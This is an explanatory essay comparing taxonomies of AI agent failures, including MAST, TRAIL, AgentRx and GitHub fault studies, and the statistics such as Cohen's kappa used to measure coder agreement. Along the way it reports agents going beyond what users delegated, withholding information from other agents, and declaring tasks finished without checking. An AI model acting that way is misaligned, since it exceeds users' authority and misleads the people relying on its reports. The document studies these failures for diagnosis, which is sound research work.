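# Why taxonomies of AI agent failures disagree, and what that does to cumulative safety knowledge

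## What an agent failure taxonomy is and how agreement is measured

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and reacting to what they return. Researchers who study agent failures usually sort them with a failure taxonomy, an organised set of named categories. A taxonomy lets a developer see which kinds of failure are frequent and decide what to fix first. In principle, it also lets research groups combine their failure counts, but this is difficult because most groups create their own categories. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of 27 papers, began with a list of more than sixty named categories.

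The research groups also differ on which failures are most common. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined more than 200 runs of multi-agent systems. The most common of the 14 categories in their taxonomy, MAST, was agents repeating steps, at 17% of failures. In *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) diagnosed 170 failed runs from four groups of tasks. Misreading a tool's output was the most common failure in two of the groups and tied for first in a third. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled 841 errors in 148 runs, of which 353 (nearly 42%) were badly formatted output or disregarded instructions.

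Studies that use evidence from outside the runs reach different results again. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) read public bug discussions on the code-sharing site GitHub and found that the most common type of failure was the breakdown of an external tool or programming interface, at 26%. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied 695 publicly reported incidents and found that in 261 of them the agent had gone beyond what the user thought they had delegated.

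### One run, several labels

A hypothetical agent run shows how careful people can disagree this much. A user asks an agent to find an hour next week when three colleagues are all free.

1. The agent requests the three calendars, and the calendar tool returns times in UTC.
2. The agent reads them as local times and picks Tuesday at two, when one colleague is busy.
3. The agent tries to create a meeting in that slot, and the tool rejects the format of the date.
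4. The agent corrects the date, the tool accepts it, and invitations go out.
5. The agent reports that it has finished, without looking at the calendars again.

The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and results is called the trace, or in some papers the trajectory. Where the failure lies in this trace depends on how failure is defined. Cemri and colleagues define it as a system not achieving its intended objective, so the whole run has failed. Barke and colleagues define it as any point at which the agent makes no progress toward a correct outcome, which covers at least steps 2 and 3. They call the first failure from which the agent does not recover the critical failure. Here that is step 2, because the agent repaired the rejected date straight away. Wang and colleagues look for a breakdown between a person and an agent that has bad consequences. They might ignore the time zone and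 count the invitations as the failure, because the user only wanted to know a free hour.

Taxonomies also differ in their unit of analysis, the thing that receives a label. Deshpande and colleagues label every error at its place in the trace, so the rejected date counts as one error and the misread calendar as another. Li and colleagues label "failure episodes", each a piece of evidence describing a single fault. Of the 467 bug discussions they used, 301 contained several episodes. Wang and colleagues label whole incidents, each with as many categories as apply.

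This choice can change how failure categories rank, even when annotators agree about every failure. Barke and colleagues marked 295 failures in 44 runs of one system, Magentic-One, but only 44 of those, one per run, enter their table of root causes. In that table, invalid tool calls, the category for step 3, account for none of the critical failures in three groups of tasks and 2% in the fourth. Deshpande and colleagues, who count every error, found formatting errors among the most common, and they rated about 44% of the errors in that part of their taxonomy as low in impact. The two groups studied partly different agents and tasks, and a formatting error need not involve a tool call, so the unit of analysis cannot explain the whole difference. It probably explains much of it, because an agent can often fix a malformed call after the tool rejects it, whereas nothing in the run above alerts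 the agent to the wrong time zone.

Once a group has chosen its unit, it needs a codebook of written definitions, with rules for cases that fall between two of them. Barke and colleagues turn their definitions into yes/no questions. For instance, asking whether the plan was correct separates an agent that strayed from a good plan from one that formed a bad plan. Li and colleagues use a rule about responsibility, under which the agent is responsible if it invents a wrong argument for a tool, but not if its request was valid and the service was down. If the tool returned a malformed response and the agent never checked it, the label is "mixed". Under that rule, the label for step 2 might depend on whether the calendar tool had marked its times as UTC.

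### Where the categories come from

Most of these taxonomies come from some version of grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss set out in 1967. The method builds a theory from qualitative data instead of testing one chosen beforehand. In the first step, open coding, a researcher reads a trace and describes each failure briefly in terms close to the text, such as "treats UTC times as local". The researcher compares each new description with the existing ones and reuses an old one where it fits (constant comparison), then groups related descriptions into broader categories. Researchers stop at saturation, when further traces add nothing new. Barke and colleagues then froze their definitions and used them to label the remaining runs, a step called closed coding.

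The procedure is systematic, but it relies heavily on the researchers' judgment. Wang and colleagues began by open-coding 200 incidents, then merged, split and rewrote categories over more than sixteen rounds before their definitions settled. They split a category when its incidents differed in what the user could have done. Li and colleagues split failures that looked alike when the cause, the diagnostic signal or the remedy differed. Both rules are sensible, but two groups applying them to the same traces could end up with different categories.

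Saturation does not remove this freedom, because it depends on the material studied. Cemri and colleagues reached saturation on traces from five multi-agent systems, so their categories may not cover the failures of a single agent working in a browser. Researchers also don't always start from scratch. Wang and colleagues sorted their incidents into three stages adapted from existing guidelines on human-AI interaction, and the taxonomy in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) combines an analysis of failed runs with categories from earlier work, including MAST.

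### Three meanings of agreement

A claim that failure studies "agree" can be about the coders, the taxonomies or the failures themselves, and evidence for one kind of agreement is weak evidence for the others.

A coder is a person or a model that assigns categories to failures. Coders agree when they work separately with the same codebook and give the same failures the same labels. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, a survey for computational linguists, explain that we can infer from such agreement that the coders understand the guidelines similarly and will probably keep applying them consistently. This property is usually called reliability.

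Even perfect agreement among coders within each taxonomy cannot show whether two taxonomies draw the same distinctions. Category names are a poor guide too, because different names can refer to much the same event and one name can cover different events. Deshpande and colleagues would call the rejected date in step 3 a "formatting error", while Barke and colleagues would call it an "invalid invocation". The name "tool failure" could cover both a broken external tool and an agent's misuse of a working one, which Li and colleagues treat as separate failures.

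Matching categories across taxonomies requires judgment. *Beyond the Leaderboard* merges "hallucinated function names" from one benchmark with "incorrect function-call counts" from another, treating both as failures to identify the right tool. A reader could reasonably object that an agent can call a real function too many times.

A category is valid if it picks out something real and useful. Artstein (2012), in *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation*, illustrates reliability with two thermometers whose readings vary by 0.1°C and 0.4°C. The steadier one is more reliable, but it could still read two degrees too high every time. Similarly, two coders who sorted failed runs by whether the trace had an odd or even number of steps would always agree, but their categories would be useless for understanding agents. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a prerequisite for showing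 validity, because there is little point in asking whether a category describes the failures accurately if coders cannot apply it consistently.

Evidence that a taxonomy is valid can come from trying to fix the failures it describes, but not from comparing coders. Cemri and colleagues, whose taxonomy has categories for missing and incorrect verification, added a check against the task's overall goals to a system called ChatDev, and its success rate on their programming tasks rose by 15.6 percentage points. This is some evidence that engineers can act on the verification categories. The evidence is weaker because a fix aimed at a different category, clearer descriptions of the agents' roles, also raised the success rate, by 9.4 points.

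### Correcting for chance

For agreement between coders there is a standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, which the statistician Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960. McHugh, in a 2012 guide for laboratory researchers, explains the reason for it. In most coding work there is no answer key. If coders are unsure and guess, some of their guesses will coincide, and a plain percentage of matching labels counts those coincidences as agreement. Kappa subtracts them:

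kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the share of items to which both coders gave the same label. For chance agreement, one multiplies the shares of items that the two coders put in each category, then adds up the products over all categories. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agree only as often as chance would predict. Negative values, which are rare in practice, mean they agree less often than that.

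Suppose two coders label two samples of 100 failures each, marking every failure as either "tool error" or "planning error", and give the same label to 90 failures in each sample. Nearly all the failures in the first sample are tool errors, while the two kinds are equally common in the second.

| | Mostly tool errors | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| Both coders choose "tool error" | 85 | 45 |
| Both coders choose "planning error" | 5 | 45 |
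| The coders differ | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Chance agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first sample each coder uses "tool error" 90% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44. In the second, chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50, or 0.80.

The lower figure reflects a real weakness. In the first sample, at least one coder chose "planning error" for 15 failures, but both chose it for only 5. In the second sample, at least one coder chose it for 55 failures and both chose it for 45. The second pair's labels are therefore much more reliable for counting planning errors, even though the coders in each pair agreed on 90 of 100 labels. McHugh cites a laboratory case with the same pattern, in which people and a machine checking biological samples for abnormalities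 agreed 94.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.555.

Kappa's correction for chance assumes that coders guess on every item, independently, and at rates that match their overall use of each category. McHugh points out that none of these assumptions is realistic for trained coders, so kappa may understate how well they agree, and recommends reporting percentage agreement alongside it. Kappa estimates can also be imprecise. With the usual standard error, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.77 for the first sample and from 0.68 to 0.92 for the second. Even with a hundred failures and two labels for each, the first sample's interval is too wide to distinguish poor agreement from good.

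Cohen's kappa covers only two coders. Fleiss' kappa handles three or more, but it has to drop any item that one of them left unlabelled. Krippendorff's alpha compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement expected by chance, and it can use every item that has at least two labels. *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (Zapf, Castell and colleagues, 2016) found in simulations that Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha give practically the same value when no labels are missing. Studies of agents often have three coders, so they can use either statistic. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) reports Fleiss' kappa for its three coders, while Barke and colleagues averaged Cohen's kappa across all pairs of coders.

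Papers often describe kappa in words such as "substantial" (0.61 to 0.80) or "almost perfect" (above 0.80). These labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls its own divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offers them as benchmarks for discussing one example. In that example, two neurologists sorted the records of 149 patients in Winnipeg by how certain a diagnosis of multiple sclerosis was. One chose "certain" for 84 patients and the other for 44. They gave the same rating to 64 of the 149, which gives a kappa of about 0.21, or "fair" on the scale. McHugh is much stricter and regards any kappa below 0.60 as inadequate.

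The sources disagree on whether kappas from different studies can be compared. McHugh describes kappa as a standardised value with the same interpretation everywhere. Zapf and colleagues warn that such comparisons may not be possible, because kappa depends heavily on how common each category is. The two samples above support the warning, since the same ten disputed labels produced a kappa of 0.44 in one and 0.80 in the other.

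Agent failure taxonomies also differ in how many categories coders can assign. Barke and colleagues' coders choose one of nine categories for each critical failure. Wang and colleagues allow several categories per incident and calculate agreement separately for each category, as if coders had answered a yes/no question about each one. For a rare category nearly every answer is "no", so, as in the first sample, a few disagreements can lower kappa a lot.

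## Taxonomies built by reading execution traces

Reading traces is the most direct way to find out how agents fail. Four research groups built taxonomies this way in 2025 and 2026, each from a different set of agents and tasks.

### A checklist for each run

Cemri and colleagues built MAST from runs of multi-agent systems, in which several agents take on different roles and send each other messages. The first version of their paper, from March 2025, covers 151 runs of five systems, using models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3. ChatDev and MetaGPT imitate software companies and write small programs. HyperAgent fixes bugs in existing software, AppWorld's agents do everyday tasks across services such as email and music streaming, and AG2 solves school-level maths problems. These tasks differ in difficulty. AG2 solved about 85% of its problems, while ChatDev got 25% of its programs right.

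The traces that Cemri and colleagues studied averaged more than 15,000 lines of text. Annotators drafted a taxonomy by open coding. Three of them then applied the draft to five traces and agreed poorly, so they split, merged, deleted and redefined categories until they reached a consensus on those traces. They tested the revised version on ten more. The published taxonomy has 14 categories, called failure modes. The paper's diagram of this process shows a different list of 15, including "disruptive backtracking", which is not in the published taxonomy.

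| Group | Failure modes | Share, March 2025 (151 runs) | Share, October 2025 (1,642 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Disobeying the task specification; disobeying a role; repeating steps; losing the conversation history; not knowing when to stop | 37.2% | 44.2% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation; not asking for clarification; drifting off the task; withholding information; ignoring another agent's input; acting against one's own reasoning | 31.4% | 32.3% |
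| Task verification | Stopping too early; missing or incomplete verification; incorrect verification | 31.4% | 23.5% |

One event can involve several failure modes. In an AppWorld run, a supervisor agent told a phone agent to log in with an email address. The phone agent read in the documentation that the username had to be a phone number, tried the email address anyway, and reported only that the login details were wrong. The supervisor never asked what was wrong with them. Cemri and colleagues identify two failures, the phone agent withholding information and the supervisor failing to ask for clarification, but a developer might well call it one misunderstanding.

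Coders using MAST mark whether each failure mode occurs anywhere in a run, so an agent that repeats a step twenty times gets one mark for repetition, the same as an agent that repeats it once. The published percentages are shares of all marks, but are easy to misread as shares of runs. In the March version, every percentage corresponds to a whole number of marks out of 382, which is about 2.5 marks per run. The most common mode, disobeying the task specification, received 15.2% of the marks, or 58, so it occurred in about 38% of the runs.

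By October 2025, Cemri and colleagues had extended the study to 1,642 runs of seven systems, adding OpenManus and Magentic-One, a general assistant for web and file tasks. Repeating steps was now the most common failure mode, at 15.7%, followed by acting against one's own reasoning, at 13.2%. Disobeying the task specification had dropped to fourth place. An intermediate version of the study, covering just over 200 tasks, put step repetition at 17%.

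The final paper also contains two different breakdowns by group. One figure shows 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5%, which come from the 1,642 runs. Another shows 37.2%, 31.4% and 31.4%, which exactly match the March percentages and so evidently still describe the original 151 runs. A language model assigned most of the labels in both sets. *Maat* (2026), which matches safeguards for multi-agent systems to MAST's modes, leaves out how frequent each mode is because the percentages had changed between versions.

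The two breakdowns don't show that verification failures became rarer, because the mix of systems and models changed between them. In the March version, AG2 had relatively few coordination failures and ChatDev relatively few verification failures, so a different mix of systems can change the overall shares even if each system fails exactly as before. And about 400 of the later runs used small open models.

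The names of the groups also changed, from "specification and system design failures" to "system design issues" and from "task verification and termination" to "task verification". The first new name is more of a diagnosis than the old one. In one run in this group, a user asked ChatDev for a chess game that accepts standard move notation, and ChatDev wrote one that takes pairs of coordinates instead. Perhaps a better-designed system would have caught this, but the trace only shows that the agents did not follow a clear instruction. So although 44.2% of marks fall in this group, we can't infer that better design would prevent 44.2% of failures.

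### Every error in a run

Deshpande and colleagues wanted to cover technical failures that MAST leaves out, such as requests rejected by a service. Their 148 traces come from two established benchmarks. For GAIA, which contains research questions that require web searches and other tools, they used a manager agent and a search agent, both running on OpenAI's o3-mini. For SWE-bench Lite, which contains real bugs from GitHub projects, they used a single Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent with a Python interpreter.

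Their taxonomy has twenty categories in three areas, most of which they justify by citing earlier research on language models:

- Reasoning errors include made-up facts or tool results, poor retrieval, misread tool output, misunderstood tasks, wrong choices of tool, bad formatting and disregarded instructions.
- System execution errors include wrong tool definitions, missing access keys, timeouts, and services that are down or limit the number of requests.
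- Planning and coordination errors include losing track of earlier context, needlessly repeating tool calls, drifting from the goal and dividing up the work badly.

Four annotators with experience in software engineering and debugging labelled the errors. The traces contain 1,987 recorded operations, such as calls to a model or a tool, and 575 of these have at least one error. On average, a run contains 5.7 errors.

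Bad formatting and disregarded instructions make up nearly 42% of these errors, partly because the researchers added constraints to the coding tasks, such as limits on output length, to produce more errors. In one trace the agent printed the whole summary of a code repository, which was an error only because the added constraint limited it to 500 characters.

The same example shows how much the count depends on where one category ends and another begins. The agent broke an explicit instruction, but the annotator chose "context handling failure", a planning category that covers forgetting instructions. Another annotator could reasonably have chosen "instruction non-compliance", a reasoning category, because it is hard to tell from the trace alone whether an agent forgot an instruction or ignored it.

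Adding constraints is sensible for the dataset's main purpose, which is to test automatic debugging tools, but it makes the 42% a poor estimate of how often agents disregard instructions in ordinary use.

### One failure per run

Barke and colleagues assign one category to each run, at the critical failure. They developed their nine categories on three groups of runs:

- In τ-bench, an agent handles orders for an online shop and talks to a customer simulated by a language model. GPT-4o failed 39 of 115 tasks.
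- Flash is a multi-agent system that follows troubleshooting guides to diagnose incidents in live cloud services. The 42 runs each contain at least one agent failure.
- The 44 runs of Magentic-One come from Who&When, an earlier dataset that names the agent and the step responsible for each failure.

To check whether the categories worked on unfamiliar runs, the annotators applied them unchanged to 45 more, 35 from the MAST collection and ten from Who&When. In total, more than half of the 170 runs came from earlier datasets, including MAST, so the evidence behind this taxonomy partly overlaps with that behind MAST.

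The most common critical failure depends heavily on the task:

| Critical failure (% of runs) | τ-bench | Flash | Magentic-One | Earlier datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinterpreting a tool's output | 20.5 | 33.3 | 34.1 | 33.3 |
| Not following instructions or the plan | 20.5 | 23.8 | 18.2 | 33.3 |
| Lacking information about what the user wants | 33.3 | 19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Inventing, altering or omitting information | 2.6 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
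| Misunderstanding the goal and planning wrongly | 15.4 | 0 | 9.1 | 6.7 |
| Running into safety policies or access restrictions | 0 | 0 | 20.5 | 2.2 |
| System failure, such as an unreachable service | 2.6 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Having no tool for the requested action | 5.1 | 0 | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Making an invalid tool call | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 |

Some of these differences are probably due to the settings. Agents in τ-bench must get details from a customer, and a third of their critical failures came from missing information. Magentic-One works on the open web, where sites can refuse access, and a fifth of its critical failures came from restrictions of some kind. Flash depends on live services and had the largest share of system failures.

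Each column covers only about 40 runs, so the smaller differences mean less. Misinterpreted tool output accounts for 8 of the 39 τ-bench runs (20.5%) and 15 of the 44 Magentic-One runs (34.1%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missing information accounts for 13 of the τ-bench runs and none of the Magentic-One runs, which is harder to attribute to chance.

Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Aegis*, also label one failure per run, but they define it as the first subtask that the agent gets wrong. They divide each task into subtasks based on the benchmark's expected tool calls. For example, changing a customer's flight to the cheapest alternative means retrieving the customer's profile, finding the reservation, finding the cheapest flight and changing the booking. They split the last step further, into judging whether the airline's rules allow the change and making the change.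 As in Barke and colleagues' study, mistakes that the agent corrects without affecting the outcome don't count.

This procedure leaves less to the annotators' judgment because the benchmark already defines a correct run. It also makes what counts as a failure depend on the benchmark's prescribed way of doing the task, including which tools to call and in what order.

The 142 failed runs come from five benchmarks covering airline bookings, retail orders, file management, a business's customer records and medical records. The agents ran on GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and o3. Song and colleagues chose their six categories to help them find out how changes to an agent's surroundings, such as its databases and tools, could prevent failures. Two are exploration failures, in which the agent does not find all the information it needs or loses track of where it is, for instance in a file system. Three are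 exploitation failures, in which the agent has the information but miscalculates, breaks a rule of the domain or disregards the user's instructions. The sixth is running out of turns or tokens (the units of text that a model processes).

Exploration failures made up 30% of failures with GPT-4.1, 27% with GPT-4.1 mini and 29% with o3. The rest were exploitation failures and exhausted limits.

Song and colleagues then tried to prevent these failures without changing the agents. They made the tools return more surrounding information, moved calculations and rule checks from the agent into the tools, and combined calls that usually follow one another. On tasks set aside for testing, success rates rose by 6.7% to 12.5% on average, depending on the model. I think this is decent evidence that the taxonomy is useful to people who build tools for agents. It is weaker evidence about whether the environment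 caused the failures, since a better tool can also compensate for a weakness in the model, for example by sorting prices for a model that sorts them badly.

Both studies include retail tasks from τ-bench, and the purpose of each taxonomy affects which failures annotators can identify in them. In Barke and colleagues' runs, the main problem was missing information about what the user wanted. Song and colleagues have no category for this, because their exploration failures concern information the agent could have retrieved from its environment. An annotator using their codebook would have to assign such a run to another category.

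### Which failure is most common?

| Study | Runs | What coders label | Most common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | 1,642 runs of multi-agent systems, including successful ones | Each of 14 modes, as present or absent in the run | Repeating steps (15.7% of marks) |
| Deshpande and colleagues | 148 runs on research questions and software bugs | Every error | Bad formatting or disregarded instructions (nearly 42% of errors) |
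| Barke and colleagues | 170 runs in four groups | The first failure from which the agent does not recover | Misinterpreting a tool's output in two groups, tied with not following instructions in a third; missing information about the user's intent in the fourth |
| Song and colleagues | 142 failed runs on five benchmarks | The first subtask the agent gets wrong | Exploitation failures and exhausted limits (70–73% together), against 27–30% for exploration failures |

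The percentages in the last column have different denominators, so ranking them against each other would be meaningless. They also depend on how finely each group divided its categories. The 42% combines two of Deshpande and colleagues' twenty categories, and exploitation failures combine three of Song and colleagues' six. If Cemri and colleagues merged repeating steps with not knowing when to stop, which seems natural, their top category would be much larger, at 28% of the marks.

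Some failures that one group reports have no category in another group's taxonomy. MAST has no mode for misinterpreting a tool's output, which is the most common failure in much of Barke and colleagues' data. It also leaves out repeated text, which the March version mentions as a common problem, because a single call to a language model can produce it without any agents. This was a reasonable choice because Cemri and colleagues were looking for failures specific to multi-agent systems, but it means the results can omit a failure that is frequent in the traces.

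Results can also differ between studies that use the same taxonomy. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026), a study of agents that can consult stronger models, applied MAST to failed runs only. The most common problems were incorrect verification and ignoring another agent's input. The latter accounts for just 1.9% of the marks in MAST's own data. On software bugs, agents often ignored the other model's input if something outside the agent decided when to consult it. On a version of τ-bench, failures between agents were much less prominent. *Ask Your Advisor* also warns that several of MAST's failure modes can only occur if agents communicate, so comparisons must account for how much communication each system allows.

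Step repetition, MAST's most common failure, also depends on the design of the system. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), MAST comes from systems whose agents share a workspace and a central coordinator. That paper studies agents that work for different people and keep their information private. It argues that three of MAST's modes, including step repetition, require a shared process and do not arise when each agent holds its own context.

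### Order and recovery

Traces are good evidence of the order in which things went wrong, which a final score or a user's complaint usually leaves out. Magentic-One's runs average 6.7 failures each, so a developer has to work out which of them mattered. Runs in Flash and τ-bench average about 1.3, so a failure found there is usually the critical one.

Researchers can read the same trace and disagree about which step caused the failure. In one Magentic-One run, the Who&When dataset labels a step as the cause, but the system later recovered from it by switching from its web-browsing agent to its file-reading agent. Barke and colleagues place the critical failure at a later step, where an agent invented a file or its location. A developer who followed the Who&When label would have fixed a problem that the system could already work around.

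Traces of successful runs are useful for the same reason. Cemri and colleagues found failure modes in runs that succeeded, and *MASIF* (2026) studies errors that do not decide the outcome, in successful and failed runs alike. Some of these errors spread to later steps, while the system absorbs others. If researchers read only failed runs, they cannot tell whether a failure mode is dangerous or merely common. For example, if agents repeat steps in 40% of failed runs and 40% of successful runs, researchers learn little from the repetition about why runs fail.

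The order of events does not establish their cause. Calling a failure critical implies that the run would have gone differently without it, but a trace contains only what happened. The statistical evidence has the same weakness. In the March data, MAST's three groups had correlations of 0.43 to 0.52 with one another, so runs with one kind of failure tended to have the others too. One failure may lead to another, as Cemri and colleagues suggest, or hard tasks could cause many unrelated failures. A checklist for the whole run cannot distinguish the two explanations. *MASIF* describes a more direct test called DoVer, which changes the suspected step in a trace and measures whether the outcome changes.

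Reading traces carefully is also slow. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per trace, or 62.5 hours for all 170. This is one reason the studies that rely on human annotators cover fewer than 200 traces each, and why Cemri and colleagues used a language model to label most of theirs.

### Users, deployment and harm

Most of these traces come from benchmarks, where the user is a written request or another language model. The simulated customer in τ-bench can leave out a detail, but it can't discover a week later that the agent returned the wrong item. Benchmarks also define success in advance. A trace can therefore show that an agent missed the benchmark's target, but not whether a real user would have found the result good enough or noticed the mistake.

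None of the four taxonomies has a category for harm, either. Deshpande and colleagues' impact ratings come closest, but nobody depended on the results of the tasks they rated. Barke and colleagues have a category for runs in which safety policies or access restrictions blocked the agent, and they count the block itself as the failure. That makes sense for explaining why the agent did not finish, but someone who studies harm might count some of those blocks as successes.

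Flash, which diagnoses incidents in live cloud services, is the main exception to the lack of deployed systems. That is probably why system failures were most common there. Bug reports contain even more system failures. When Li and colleagues matched the failures they had collected from GitHub to MAST, 63% fell into types with no MAST counterpart. They also inspected 50 of the failures individually and judged that MAST could not express 39. But MAST makes finer distinctions about coordination between agents, so execution traces and bug reports complement each other.

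Taxonomies built from traces can cover only systems whose traces researchers can get. Cemri and colleagues excluded closed commercial systems because their traces were not available, so the largest of the four datasets is missing many of the agents that people use.

Finally, many of the traces come from models that newer ones have since superseded, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and GPT-4.1. Even the τ-bench runs in Barke and colleagues' 2026 study used GPT-4o. The categories may well still apply to newer models, since an agent of any ability can misread a tool's output. I would be much more careful with the frequencies, because better models may make fewer formatting mistakes and take on longer tasks in which other failures have more time to develop.

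There is little direct evidence on how fast the frequencies change. Song and colleagues found nearly the same share of exploration failures in all three models they tested, while the shares in Barke and colleagues' data varied widely between tasks, so the task might matter more than the model. But OpenAI released all three models in April 2025, so the similar shares are weak evidence about models released a year or more later.

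## Taxonomies built from bug reports, incident records and threat models

Execution traces rarely show whom an agent harmed. Other research groups work from records such as developers' bug reports, press coverage of accidents and security teams' lists of possible attacks. These records include failures that traces lack, but they also omit many, because someone first had to notice or imagine the failure and think it worth recording.

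### Faults that developers fixed

Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, looked for defects in the software that agents run on. They chose 40 Python projects on GitHub, each with more than 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity) and at least 30 issues (users' bug reports and requests). They collected closed issues and merged pull requests, which are code changes a project has accepted, and filtered out those unrelated to bugs. GPT-4.1 did the last round of filtering, which left 13,602 items. In a test on 68 items, it identified 97% of the real bugs but classified only 83% of all the items correctly, so a fair number of the 13,602 are probably not bugs.

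The taxonomy itself comes from a much smaller set, a random sample of 385 items that Shah and colleagues drew in proportion to the types of project and coded by hand. Of these, 234 came from frameworks for building agents and only 37 from finished applications. The taxonomy has 34 fault types in 14 categories and four broad areas. The published counts add up to 370 faults.

| Area | Faults | Largest category |
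|---|---|---|
| System infrastructure and reliability | 155 (42%) | Installing and updating other software that the project needs (72) |
| Agent reasoning and control | 86 (23%) | Communicating with the language model (48) |
| Context and memory | 67 (18%) | Interpreting inputs (59) |
| Tools and integration | 62 (17%) | Using files, databases and other resources (21) |

"Reasoning" means something different here than in the taxonomies built from traces. The 48 faults in communicating with the language model include wrong model settings, outdated calls to a provider's interface and miscounted tokens, any of which could occur even when the agent reasons well. In one case, the AutoGen framework reported the wrong token usage for GPT-4o.

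For each fault, the researchers also coded the symptom that developers saw and the root cause. In one case, the symptom was an error when installing the crewAI framework on Windows, and the root cause was that crewAI relied on a library that did not support Windows. The most common root causes were mismatched data formats (28%) and "dependency drift" (22%), in which a project's assumptions about other software no longer hold.

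Coding symptoms and causes separately lets researchers ask which symptoms point to which causes. Some of the links are close to true by definition, such as the finding that 26 of 28 installation errors came from dependency drift. A more informative finding is that in 12 of 24 cases where agents repeated steps or violated their assigned role, the root cause was a problem in how the software kept track of the agent's state, although 24 cases are very few. A trace might show only the repetition, whereas a bug report with an accepted fix also shows what the developers changed, which is better evidence of the cause.

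Relying on fixed bugs can also leave out failures in the agents' own behaviour. Shah and colleagues excluded reports that nobody could reproduce, which is sensible because such reports often don't reveal a cause. However, a language model can respond differently to the same input, so the excluded reports may well contain many of these failures. Odd agent behaviour accounts for only 7% of the symptoms in the study, but this is only weak evidence that it is rare.

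The researchers then asked 145 practitioners how relevant each fault type was to their work. The average rating was 3.97 out of 5, and about 84% of respondents thought the taxonomy covered the faults they had met. The survey was not fully independent of the data, because some respondents were among the main contributors to the same projects. It also measured how familiar the categories were rather than how often the faults occur. Infrastructure had the most faults of the four areas but the lowest average rating (3.93), while tools and integration had the fewest faults and the highest rating (4.04). These differences are small, but they give no sign that practitioners consider the most frequent faults the most relevant.

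The survey was more useful for finding gaps in the taxonomy. One respondent wrote that many failures involve output that "looks correct but is logically wrong". Others mentioned agents that misunderstand each other's messages, workflows that stall while waiting for human approval, and agents that keep calling services after finishing the task. Several of these resemble failures that Cemri and colleagues found in traces. They may be missing from the taxonomy because they are hard to reproduce or to fix with one code change.

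Shah and colleagues wrote mainly for people who design, build and debug agent software. A category such as "dependency and environment management" helps these readers work out where to look for a fault. It is much less useful for choosing between language models, since most of these faults would remain after a switch to a better model.

### What papers discuss and what developers report

Li and colleagues compared failures from GitHub projects with failures described in research papers. They built an initial codebook from 397 descriptions in papers published over about five years, then applied it to 1,196 failures from 229 GitHub projects. They added a type when several GitHub failures shared a mechanism that the codebook lacked. The finished taxonomy has 65 types, and their frequencies differ greatly between the two sources.

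| Failure type | Share in papers | Share on GitHub |
|---|---|---|
| An external tool or programming interface fails | 2.8% | 26.3% |
| The agent misuses a tool | 2.8% | 14.9% |
| Badly formatted input | 0% | 5.4% |
| Unsafe code execution | 0.5% | 5.2% |
| The agent misinterprets what it perceives | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| Planning failure | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Failure to generalise | 4.3% | 0.1% |

Li and colleagues also coded the stage at which each failure arose. On GitHub, 77% of failures arose while the agent was carrying out its task, compared with 31% in papers. The planning stage accounted for 25% of failures in papers, and the underlying model and its training for 30%, but each accounted for only about 6% on GitHub.

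Li and colleagues describe the contrast as a difference in which failures each source makes visible, which need not match how often those failures happen. They reject the conclusion that researchers study the wrong failures.

Caution is needed partly because a record means something different in each source. A paper might describe one failure in detail because it is typical of hundreds, but the description still counts as one record. Researchers also choose which failures to write about. A planning mistake can motivate a new planning method, so it is more likely to appear in a paper than a brief weather service outage.

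Developers are more likely to report some failures than others. In the calendar example from the first section, a developer could paste the error message about the date into a bug report. The misread time zone produced no message, so it might be noticed only when a colleague missed the meeting. Even then, the user might not report it to the project, because the maintainers usually can't retrain the language model. Planning mistakes and model weaknesses could therefore be very common but appear in few GitHub issues.

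The search terms may have widened the difference between GitHub and the literature. Li and colleagues searched GitHub for words such as "timeout", "wrong tool" and "crash", which favour failures during execution and were not in their literature search. The results also varied with the phrases used to find agent projects. Across four groups of these phrases, the share of failures in the execution stage ranged from 51% to 89%. Even the lowest figure is well above the 31% in papers, but the figures vary too much to give a single GitHub profile to compare with the literature.

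Li and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations for the gap in execution-stage failures. The gap is 46.6 percentage points, and it stayed between 43 and 47 points when they reweighted the projects, capped how many failures each could contribute or left out the ten largest. Including theoretical papers didn't explain the gap either, since it was 47.2 points when they kept only 22 empirical studies of agents based on language models. The contrast between the two collections is therefore solid, but these checks all reuse the same public records, so they can't be used to estimate how many failures went unreported.

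The two GitHub studies also differ. Tool misuse accounts for 15% of the failures in Li and colleagues' GitHub data, while faulty tool invocation accounts for only 3% of the faults that Shah and colleagues coded. Shah and colleagues' largest category is software installation and updates. The studies' inclusion rules probably explain a good part of the difference. Li and colleagues removed conventional software defects that did not involve an agent's behaviour, which probably excluded many installation and update problems. Shah and colleagues required evidence that developers had resolved the fault, which tends to exclude failures in other companies' services because a project can rarely fix them.

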